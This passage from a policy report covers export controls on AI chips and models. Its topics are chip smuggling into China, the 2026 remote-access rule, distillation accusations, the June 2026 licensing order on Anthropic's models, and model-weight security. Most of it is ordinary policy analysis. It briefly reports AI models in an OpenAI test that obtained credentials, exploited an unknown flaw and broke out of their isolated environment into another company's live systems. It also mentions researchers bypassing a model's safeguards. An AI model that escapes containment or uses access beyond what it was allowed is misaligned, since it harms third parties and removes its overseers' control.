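- If they detect 25%: 300,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 million
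- If they detect 10%: 300,000 ÷ 0.1 = 3 million

The estimate of smuggled computing power varies by a factor of eight depending on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It assumes a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat smuggler can expose all their earlier shipments.

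Some allegations may be false, and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumed that about 80% of the reporting was accurate and made further deductions for the biggest cases. These adjustments lowered its median estimate to about 530,000, less than half of what the 25% detection rate alone would give.

Epoch AI estimated the number of resold chips by multiplying the number of brokers by the number of chips each one sells. Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, so brokers advertise, and American newspapers found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Their sales are much less clear, so Epoch AI assumed that a typical broker sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also added an allowance for chips that bypass the brokers. Its median estimate was 700,000 chips, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

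Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China computing power equal to roughly 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, but only about 3% of the world's total. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's computing power.

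Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but said the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS (2025)). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest chips.

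These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it appears. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for counting resales. The estimates also depend heavily on a few cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors announced a single indictment.

Trade statistics provide a separate check that does not depend on guesses about detection rates. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries' trade records can differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying the same goods differently.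 It also leaves out any servers smuggled by other routes.

Individual shipments are much harder to trace. C4ADS (2026) searched trade data for restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in all.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Neither is fully settled, and the evidence is much stronger in one than in the other.

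In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert its products to China, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also allege that the group used false documents and staged non-working servers for a US inspector (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*).

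Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls and obstruction of justice. The plea does not establish whether Liaw or Chang is guilty, or how much reached China. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant. After an independent review, the company said that its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*). Because the amount diverted is uncertain, Epoch AI assumed that it was between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers.

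Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is suspected of smuggling chips to China because many of its processors are unaccounted for. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 or so are. Epoch AI allows in its model for the possibility that none of them went to China.

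Authorities have investigated Megaspeed for more than two years. In November 2026 the United States put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, Business Standard reports, but a listing does not require proof in court. Singapore complained that the Americans had given it little information or help for its own inquiry. Malaysia's trade minister said there was no credible evidence against the Malaysian subsidiary and no formal request from abroad to investigate it. Three days later the ministry said it had not cleared anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The company, the chips and the export law are in different countries, and each government seems to have waited for another to produce the evidence.

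Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, as the Associated Press reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). It could do this without smuggling any chips, regardless of what happened to the missing ones.

### Why renting was legal

Remote access means renting computing power from a data centre in another country. A company in Shanghai can send its data and code to Malaysia over the internet, run the code on chips there, and download the result.

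BIS, the US export control agency, used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers to be careful when a data centre trained AI models for Chinese companies, but only because the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A year later, BIS (2026) confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign offices needed licences for chips, but said that genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they had.

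The US government may have had reasons not to restrict rental. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that allowing it let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, preserved the market share of American cloud services, and left the government a restriction it could impose later. A cloud provider can also end a customer's access, which isn't possible with a smuggled chip. But it is doubtful that Washington could see much. Malaysia did not require data centres to reveal their customers, and when ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers how much of their computing power served Chinese companies, none would say.

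ChinaTalk nevertheless tried to estimate how much computing power China gets from each source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

On these figures, renting provides about 36% of China's computing power, well above IFP's 24%. ChinaTalk considers this the least certain of its estimates. It used what is known about particular sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones.

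During training, these chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the customer only has to upload the training data and download the weights. The time data takes to travel between China and the data centre is therefore not a convincing reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use the chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk cites it as one. China's restrictions on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

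Renting chips abroad is dangerous because a Chinese developer could train a model in Malaysia and bring home the weights, which the police could then run on a few chips of their own. Restricting rentals would do little to stop surveillance directly, since a security service is unlikely to process its surveillance files in a foreign data centre.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS restricted renting in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies (those based in, or owned from, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo).

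The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS already uses to rate chips. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore give restricted companies the use of about 750 H100s before the licence requirement applies. That is far too few to train a frontier model but more than enough to run a finished model or adapt an open-weight one, so the requirement mainly restricts developers that want to build their own. WilmerHale notes that the Biden administration's diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

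The rule also covers some obvious ways around the limit. If several data centres operate as one, BIS counts their combined computing power. A licence may also be necessary when a customer outside China trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre will not tell its supplier enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

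Chips already abroad were harder to bring under an export law, so BIS treated a change in their use as a transfer. If a data centre in Johor starts renting more computing power than permitted to a Chinese company, it needs a licence even though the chips stay where they are. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

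To reduce smuggling, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the United Arab Emirates now faces a licence requirement too, except for certain approved organisations. The United States had moved the Emirates into a favoured export group only four months earlier. The Commerce Department also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

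"Commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users, are exempt. The exemption does not cover anything that generates new text, images or code. It spares ordinary business but is not based on human rights, so a social media feed that buried political posts might qualify if it was a commercial product.

It is unclear how long the exemption lasts. Katten points out that the rule exempts recommender systems, but its introduction says that data centres serving them need a licence after 90 days. ByteDance and Alibaba both run recommender systems and build advanced AI models, so somebody would also have to check which of the two their rented chips were being used for.

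The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has authority for everything in the rule.

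Data centres inside the United States are another gap, since the new rule covers only foreign ones. The Carnegie Endowment had noted in May that BIS can do little about domestic ones because selling chips to a company operating in the country is not an export, even if its parent is foreign. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) argues that Congress should restrict Chinese companies' access to American AI chips wherever the chips are.

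### The first weeks

Some data centre companies have already changed their plans. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai-based operator, cancelled a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier and gave up its deposit. Mint's source says Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing. The timing suggests the rule was the reason, but Damac has not confirmed this.

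Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026, probably needs a licence to keep serving ByteDance, its major Chinese customer. It signed an American AI company as a customer in September, before the licensing rule appeared, and wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. Mint reports that some other operators have contracts that let them drop Chinese customers if US export rules change.

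If American companies take over these chips, the rule will have moved computing power from China's developers to their competitors. Whether that happens depends on how many licences BIS grants. BIS reviews applications case by case, but operators in Southeast Asia expect few approvals. Industry estimates cited by The Straits Times suggest that about half of Malaysia's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, so there may be a lot of capacity to reallocate. Nobody has yet measured a fall in China's use of rented chips.

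The rule could also lead some companies that rent out chips to smuggle them instead. People in the industry told Mint that some small operators with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to disappear and send their chips to China. This would be worse for the United States than renting, because a chip rented out in Malaysia can be reassigned, while a smuggled one probably can't be recovered.

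### Can anyone check where the chips are?

In 2025 the United States had eight export control officers at its embassies to check on exported technology, only one of them in Southeast Asia. Mint reports that the total should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. More officers would help, but the Super Micro case suggests that smugglers can use fake servers to fool an officer who counts them in a warehouse.

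Local customs officers catch some shipments. Malaysia has required permits for the export of American AI chips since July 2025. In October 2026 its officers seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, where they had seized 72 in June, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The October shipment was worth about 0.4% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian trade figures.

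Chips could also help to show where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer with its secret key, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets the answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away and cannot be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays. A chip that never answers might be in China, or it might be broken or disconnected. The check is therefore better at confirming that a chip is outside China than at finding smuggled ones, but it would help inspectors decide where to look. A dummy server could not give the right answer, and regulators would not need years to notice that 50,000 of one company's chips were unaccounted for.

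Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip is in. The software is optional, so a smuggler would not use it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks for advanced AI chips and require companies to report diversion. It gained support in November 2026 after scrutiny of the ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. The act was not yet law, but Business Standard reported that Congress might include it in the annual defence bill, which the newspaper expected to pass in December.

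Nvidia opposes a legal requirement for chips to report their location, and its supporters say it cannot keep track of everything it has sold. Foreign buyers may also object to chips that report to an American company, and Ansari lists such concerns about sovereignty among the main obstacles to controlling AI through hardware. Chinese officials have already cited security as a reason to avoid Nvidia's chips. Compulsory tracking could give other governments the same reason, and Huawei would probably benefit.

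Even a perfect location check would not detect renting, because a rented chip stays where it should be. To detect it, regulators need to know who the customer is and what the chips are doing. Ansari thinks customer checks will be feasible soon, but warns that a customer can spread its work across several providers. Cloud companies already record power use and network traffic, and researchers have used such data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy. The data might also show whether a customer who claims to be working on a recommender system is really training a language model. But no one has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work, as a company hiding a training run would.

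A meter built into the chip might be harder to fool. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into wide use. Until then, enforcing the November rule will depend largely on what data centre operators tell their suppliers about their customers.

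## Can access to the models themselves be withheld?

Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the models' answers. They can refuse a customer or close an account at any time, whereas a chipmaker cannot stop a customer from using a chip it has already sold. But cutting off customers achieves less if they can train another model on answers they have already collected, and it does not stop anyone who has stolen the weights or downloaded a model that another developer published.

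### Whom developers refuse

American AI companies themselves chose most of the limits they place on customers. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where companies may connect their software to its models. The list leaves out China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus, but it includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Myanmar, Eritrea and Sudan. It therefore looks much more like a list of countries the US does not consider adversaries than a list of governments that respect human rights.

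Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused customers whose owners control them from a country it does not serve, wherever those customers operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned by businesses based in such countries. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. An executive put the cost to Anthropic's revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

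To apply these rules, a developer must know who its customers are. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask a business for its legal name, address, registration number and intended use, and may check the answers against official records. It may ask individuals for a selfie and a passport or similar document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar requirements. Both companies check only some customers, and a customer that fails OpenAI's check can keep the access it already has.

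Such checks can confirm that a company exists and that a person's passport is real. They are much worse at showing who will benefit from the model's answers, and a customer's description of its intended use is only a promise. A developer learns more once the customer starts sending requests. Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use Fable 5, one of its most capable models, for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. This makes misuse easier to detect, but it also keeps a journalist's confidential requests on Anthropic's servers.

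A customer that one company turns away may also go to another. The Information reports that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Anthropic's coding tool the week after Anthropic announced its identity checks, and was using OpenAI's within days. The co-founder did not know whether the checks had caused the loss of access. One developer's limits will do little unless its competitors apply similar ones, and no American law yet sets a common standard.

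### What distillation can copy

Developers also limit what customers may do with a model's answers. OpenAI lets customers use the answers to build software that classifies data, as long as they do not distribute the software. It also forbids them to extract data from its services without permission. American security agencies accuse Chinese companies of breaking such terms on an enormous scale.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation on 8 September 2026 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from American models in millions of requests since at least late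 2024. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI and say that it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered it.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on general sale for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, so its answers can only have influenced the last stages of training. These problems don't disprove the general accusation,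 but they are reasons to be careful with the specific claims.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless the next day. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations* (2026), a spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and that American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also accused Washington of using its security agencies to serve private commercial interests. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to the country's own technological strength.

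The two governments are partly arguing about different things. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but saying that it is common does not answer the charge that these companies broke their suppliers' terms. When American officials raised the issue at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

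A developer that distils a stronger model trains its own model on only the useful answers from the stronger one. In a 2024 paper that Reuters describes, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had another OpenAI model translate them, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained one of Alibaba's models further on these. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because one expensive query can be used many times.

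Distillation is particularly helpful for teaching a model to reason. Developers train for this partly by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training software strengthens whatever led to the correct answers. This doesn't work if the model never gets the answer right. Training it on a few thousand worked solutions from a better model can get it to succeed sometimes, and then it can improve through its own attempts. But those attempts use a great deal of compute, which the developer still needs to obtain.

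The teacher's answers are also a small part of a model's training material. Developers train frontier models on trillions of words, so ten billion tokens of answers would be less than 1% of the total. Because the answers are well chosen, they can improve a model's coding and use of software tools disproportionately, but they cannot replace the broad knowledge it gets from the rest. Reuters likewise concludes that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper models but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

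Several specialists think the American agencies exaggerate the role of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on a stronger model's answers is a very useful first step in teaching a model to reason, but argues that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. After Anthropic made its own accusations in February 2026, the newsletter Interconnects found that the companies' alleged use of Anthropic's models varied widely. Moonshot allegedly had 3.4 million exchanges with the models and MiniMax more than 13 million. DeepSeek's use was so limited that Interconnects expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

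Another newsletter, Interconnected, expects that if American companies could end distillation completely, the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies with plenty of their own data. Developers can also use open-weight models as teachers. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, points out that the best of these are now strong enough to reduce the need for closed models.

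Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in attributing the success of these Chinese competitors to distillation, because the competitors' cheaper models are winning customers in the United States. The agencies do not sell models, but part of their purpose is to protect an American lead. Writers who sell advice about open models, or invest in Chinese technology, may have the opposite bias. The number of requests indicates how much the Chinese companies took, but not how much this improved their models. Most plausibly, distillation saves them months of work on particular skills, while their own training and research account for most of what their models can do.

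The advisory recommends that American companies look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly change their models' answers to suspected distillers. Changing answers could hurt innocent customers. If a developer wrongly suspected a hospital, the hospital would receive worse answers and might never find out.

### The letter of 12 June

In June 2026, for the first time, the US government used export controls to decide who could use a running AI model. As a result, for more than two weeks almost nobody could use either of the two models affected.

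Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that wanted to find and repair flaws in their own software. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

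Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

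Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow bypass, used to find a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government took the bypass much more seriously. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that it could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

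Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including China's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could have got everything in the report from a Chinese model. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have feared that someone would find a broader bypass. Mythos 5 was also much better at hacking than the flaws in Amazon's report suggest.

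On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access this way, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter did not exempt anyone from the licence requirement for Fable 5.

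The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more requests for harmless programming help than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, to report serious bypasses of its safeguards quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for testing.

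### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an export might reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some basis for fearing this, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

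In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that the government might be controlling:

| What needs a licence | Who would lose access | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreigners who can obtain the model itself, mainly the developer's own staff | Good |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable |
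| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Doubtful |

Export law applies most easily to a model's weights, because whoever receives them has received the technology. The abandoned diffusion rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. But a customer who types a question into Fable 5 never receives its weights. Mayer Brown cites three opinions from the Commerce Department's export control agency, dating from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export. The pending Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to such use by foreigners.

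A customer with employees in Canada sued the government, arguing that it had exceeded its powers. Lifting the controls removed the immediate problem, but the department still claims this power. The agency's November rule on rented chips faces a similar legal doubt, though it at least starts with the shipment of a physical product.

The June order was also a poor way to protect human rights. It shut out a Canadian nurse and a Chinese dissident living in California as completely as a Russian spy. The ban itself did not apply to Americans, whatever they did with the model. The government could have used its power over military intelligence services more narrowly by naming the countries and organisations it feared. Anthropic would still have had to identify them, but not to establish every user's nationality.

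The government soon influenced access to a competitor's model too. In late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. According to the law firm Steptoe, the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) describes the result as a licensing system that the government denies exists, with rules that officials seem to make up as they go.

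Anthropic and its critics agree on part of the remedy. The company said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that every developer would know in advance when it needed a licence. None of these proposals would make a customer's human rights record a reason for refusal unless legislators added it.

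### How allies reacted

The European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, challenged reporters to find a more trusted partner than Europe. The lost offer gave politicians in Brussels an example of what they had worried about for years, that Washington could switch off technology Europe relied on.

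The G7 leaders were meeting in France that week. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He pleaded with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and promised more money for French AI companies. But he also said that democracies want to keep advanced AI from authoritarian governments. He therefore objected to Washington treating its allies like adversaries, not to withholding access in general.

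The shutdown also hurt people defending computer systems. More than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that it deprived defenders of their strongest tools, DW reports. At the G7, governments discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most capable models. That would address Macron's complaint, but Chatham House expects it to increase other countries' fears of a growing gap between countries with access and those without. A poor democracy outside the scheme would have weaker defences through no fault of its own.

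### Keeping the weights from thieves

Distillation copies some of a model's skills, but a government that stole the weights would have all of them, and the developer could not cut off its access.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, define five levels of security according to the attackers they should stop:

1. Amateurs
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets
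3. Criminal gangs and people inside the company
4. Ordinary operations by the states that are best at hacking
5. Operations to which those states give top priority

RAND's fifth level is meant to withstand an attack by about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve this level and that developers would need help from national security agencies to do so. A developer at the third level might be safe from a small dictatorship with few hackers, but it could not expect to be safe from China, which has the skill and an obvious reason to give frontier AI top priority.

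One defence is to limit how quickly data can leave the servers. A file of one terabyte contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so at one million bits per second, copying it would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

That would give the developer time to notice. The limit is harder to apply to a model with many users, since 100 million answers of 10 kilobytes each also add up to a terabyte. Selling a model through other companies' clouds, as Anthropic does with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, can increase the number of places that need protection.

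A developer can badly misjudge its own defences, as OpenAI did in July 2026. It was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained passwords or similar credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. No one stole any model weights, but a company that cannot contain its own models during a test may also struggle to keep a foreign intelligence service out of its servers.

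Export controls do little to prevent theft because thieves ignore licensing rules. Governments could require developers to meet one of RAND's security levels, but stricter security has drawbacks. Excluding foreign employees would remove some possible spies but also a large part of the workforce. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the share of technical staff born abroad at up to 70% in leading American labs. Limiting how many people of any nationality can reach the weights would probably be less disruptive and would also protect against bribed Americans.

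### Should democracies restrict open-weight models?

None of these controls works on an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the weights and users can train away the safeguards. Sometimes the safeguards are weak to begin with. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The argument for restricting publication is based on this permanence. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can add a classifier, as Anthropic did in June, or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither to copies that others have already downloaded. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose denying access, accept that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed. Publishing its weights would let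 every security service in the world use the model without those safeguards.

Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models, and American or European law cannot stop them. Lambert notes that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping committed China to openness and open source as a strategy. A democracy could ban its own citizens from using Chinese models, but the Chinese police would still have them. It could also stop its own developers from publishing model weights, but that would help only if their models were better than those already available.

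A sensible rule would compare a new model with the best one that anyone can already download. An American developer could publish a model that was no more dangerous than that one, but not one as capable as Mythos. Each more capable Chinese release would raise the limit, so the rule would only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities until Chinese developers matched them. The delay would still help against hacking if defenders used the time to repair software. But a government that wants to profile its citizens can probably do so with models it can already download.

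The case for openness has strengthened since June. A country that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not need Washington's permission, and its hospitals do not have to send patients' data abroad. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban made open models more attractive because no country can suddenly switch them off. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries afraid of losing American AI will probably turn to Chinese products.

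Some developers tried to profit from that fear. The day after Lutnick's letter, China's Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and promised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the American order. The advertising may have been a response, but training such a model takes longer than a day or two, so the developers must have started before the order.

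Governments' earlier choices are better evidence. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese model. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models also rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of traffic to its top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to the model they choose. It does not count customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so these figures exaggerate China's share of all AI use. Most of the rise came before June, which suggests that price and quality mattered more than fear of an American ban.

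Few countries could respond by training a frontier model of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, which would multiply it by 8 to 43 over three years. They think smaller states can realistically control where a model runs, what data it receives and how officials use it, and should keep open-weight models in reserve. They compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

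Open weights can also help people whose own government would cut them off from AI. Someone in a repressive country can run a small model on a personal computer without an account or a connection that censors could watch. A Chinese model will have learned from censored material, but the user can train it further, which they can't do with a closed, state-approved chatbot. Neither the developer nor any government can see what the user is doing, which makes open weights both useful to these people and dangerous.

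Relying on Chinese releases has its own risk, because Beijing can stop its companies from publishing models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think it might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. China is already preparing to restrict some of what its companies share. The export controls it proposed in October 2026 cover some technologies for large models. A country that had already downloaded a model would keep it, but the model would soon be out of date.

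Democracies could reduce that dependence by publishing good open-weight models themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the G7 that democracies should produce the second most capable AI in the world as well as the first. If those models were no more dangerous than the available Chinese ones, publishing them would give repressive governments little they did not already have. It would also give allies a reason to accept tighter limits on the few models that are much more capable.

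## How far behind are developers in restricted countries, and why?

In tests run during 2026, the best Chinese models usually performed about as well as the best American models from four to eight months earlier. Some widely reported figures that show the two countries almost level come from tests that are poor at separating strong models. Chip controls probably explain a good part of the gap, but nobody has found a reliable way to measure how much. The evidence is about China because no other restricted country has a developer near the frontier.

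### Tests that give the gap in months

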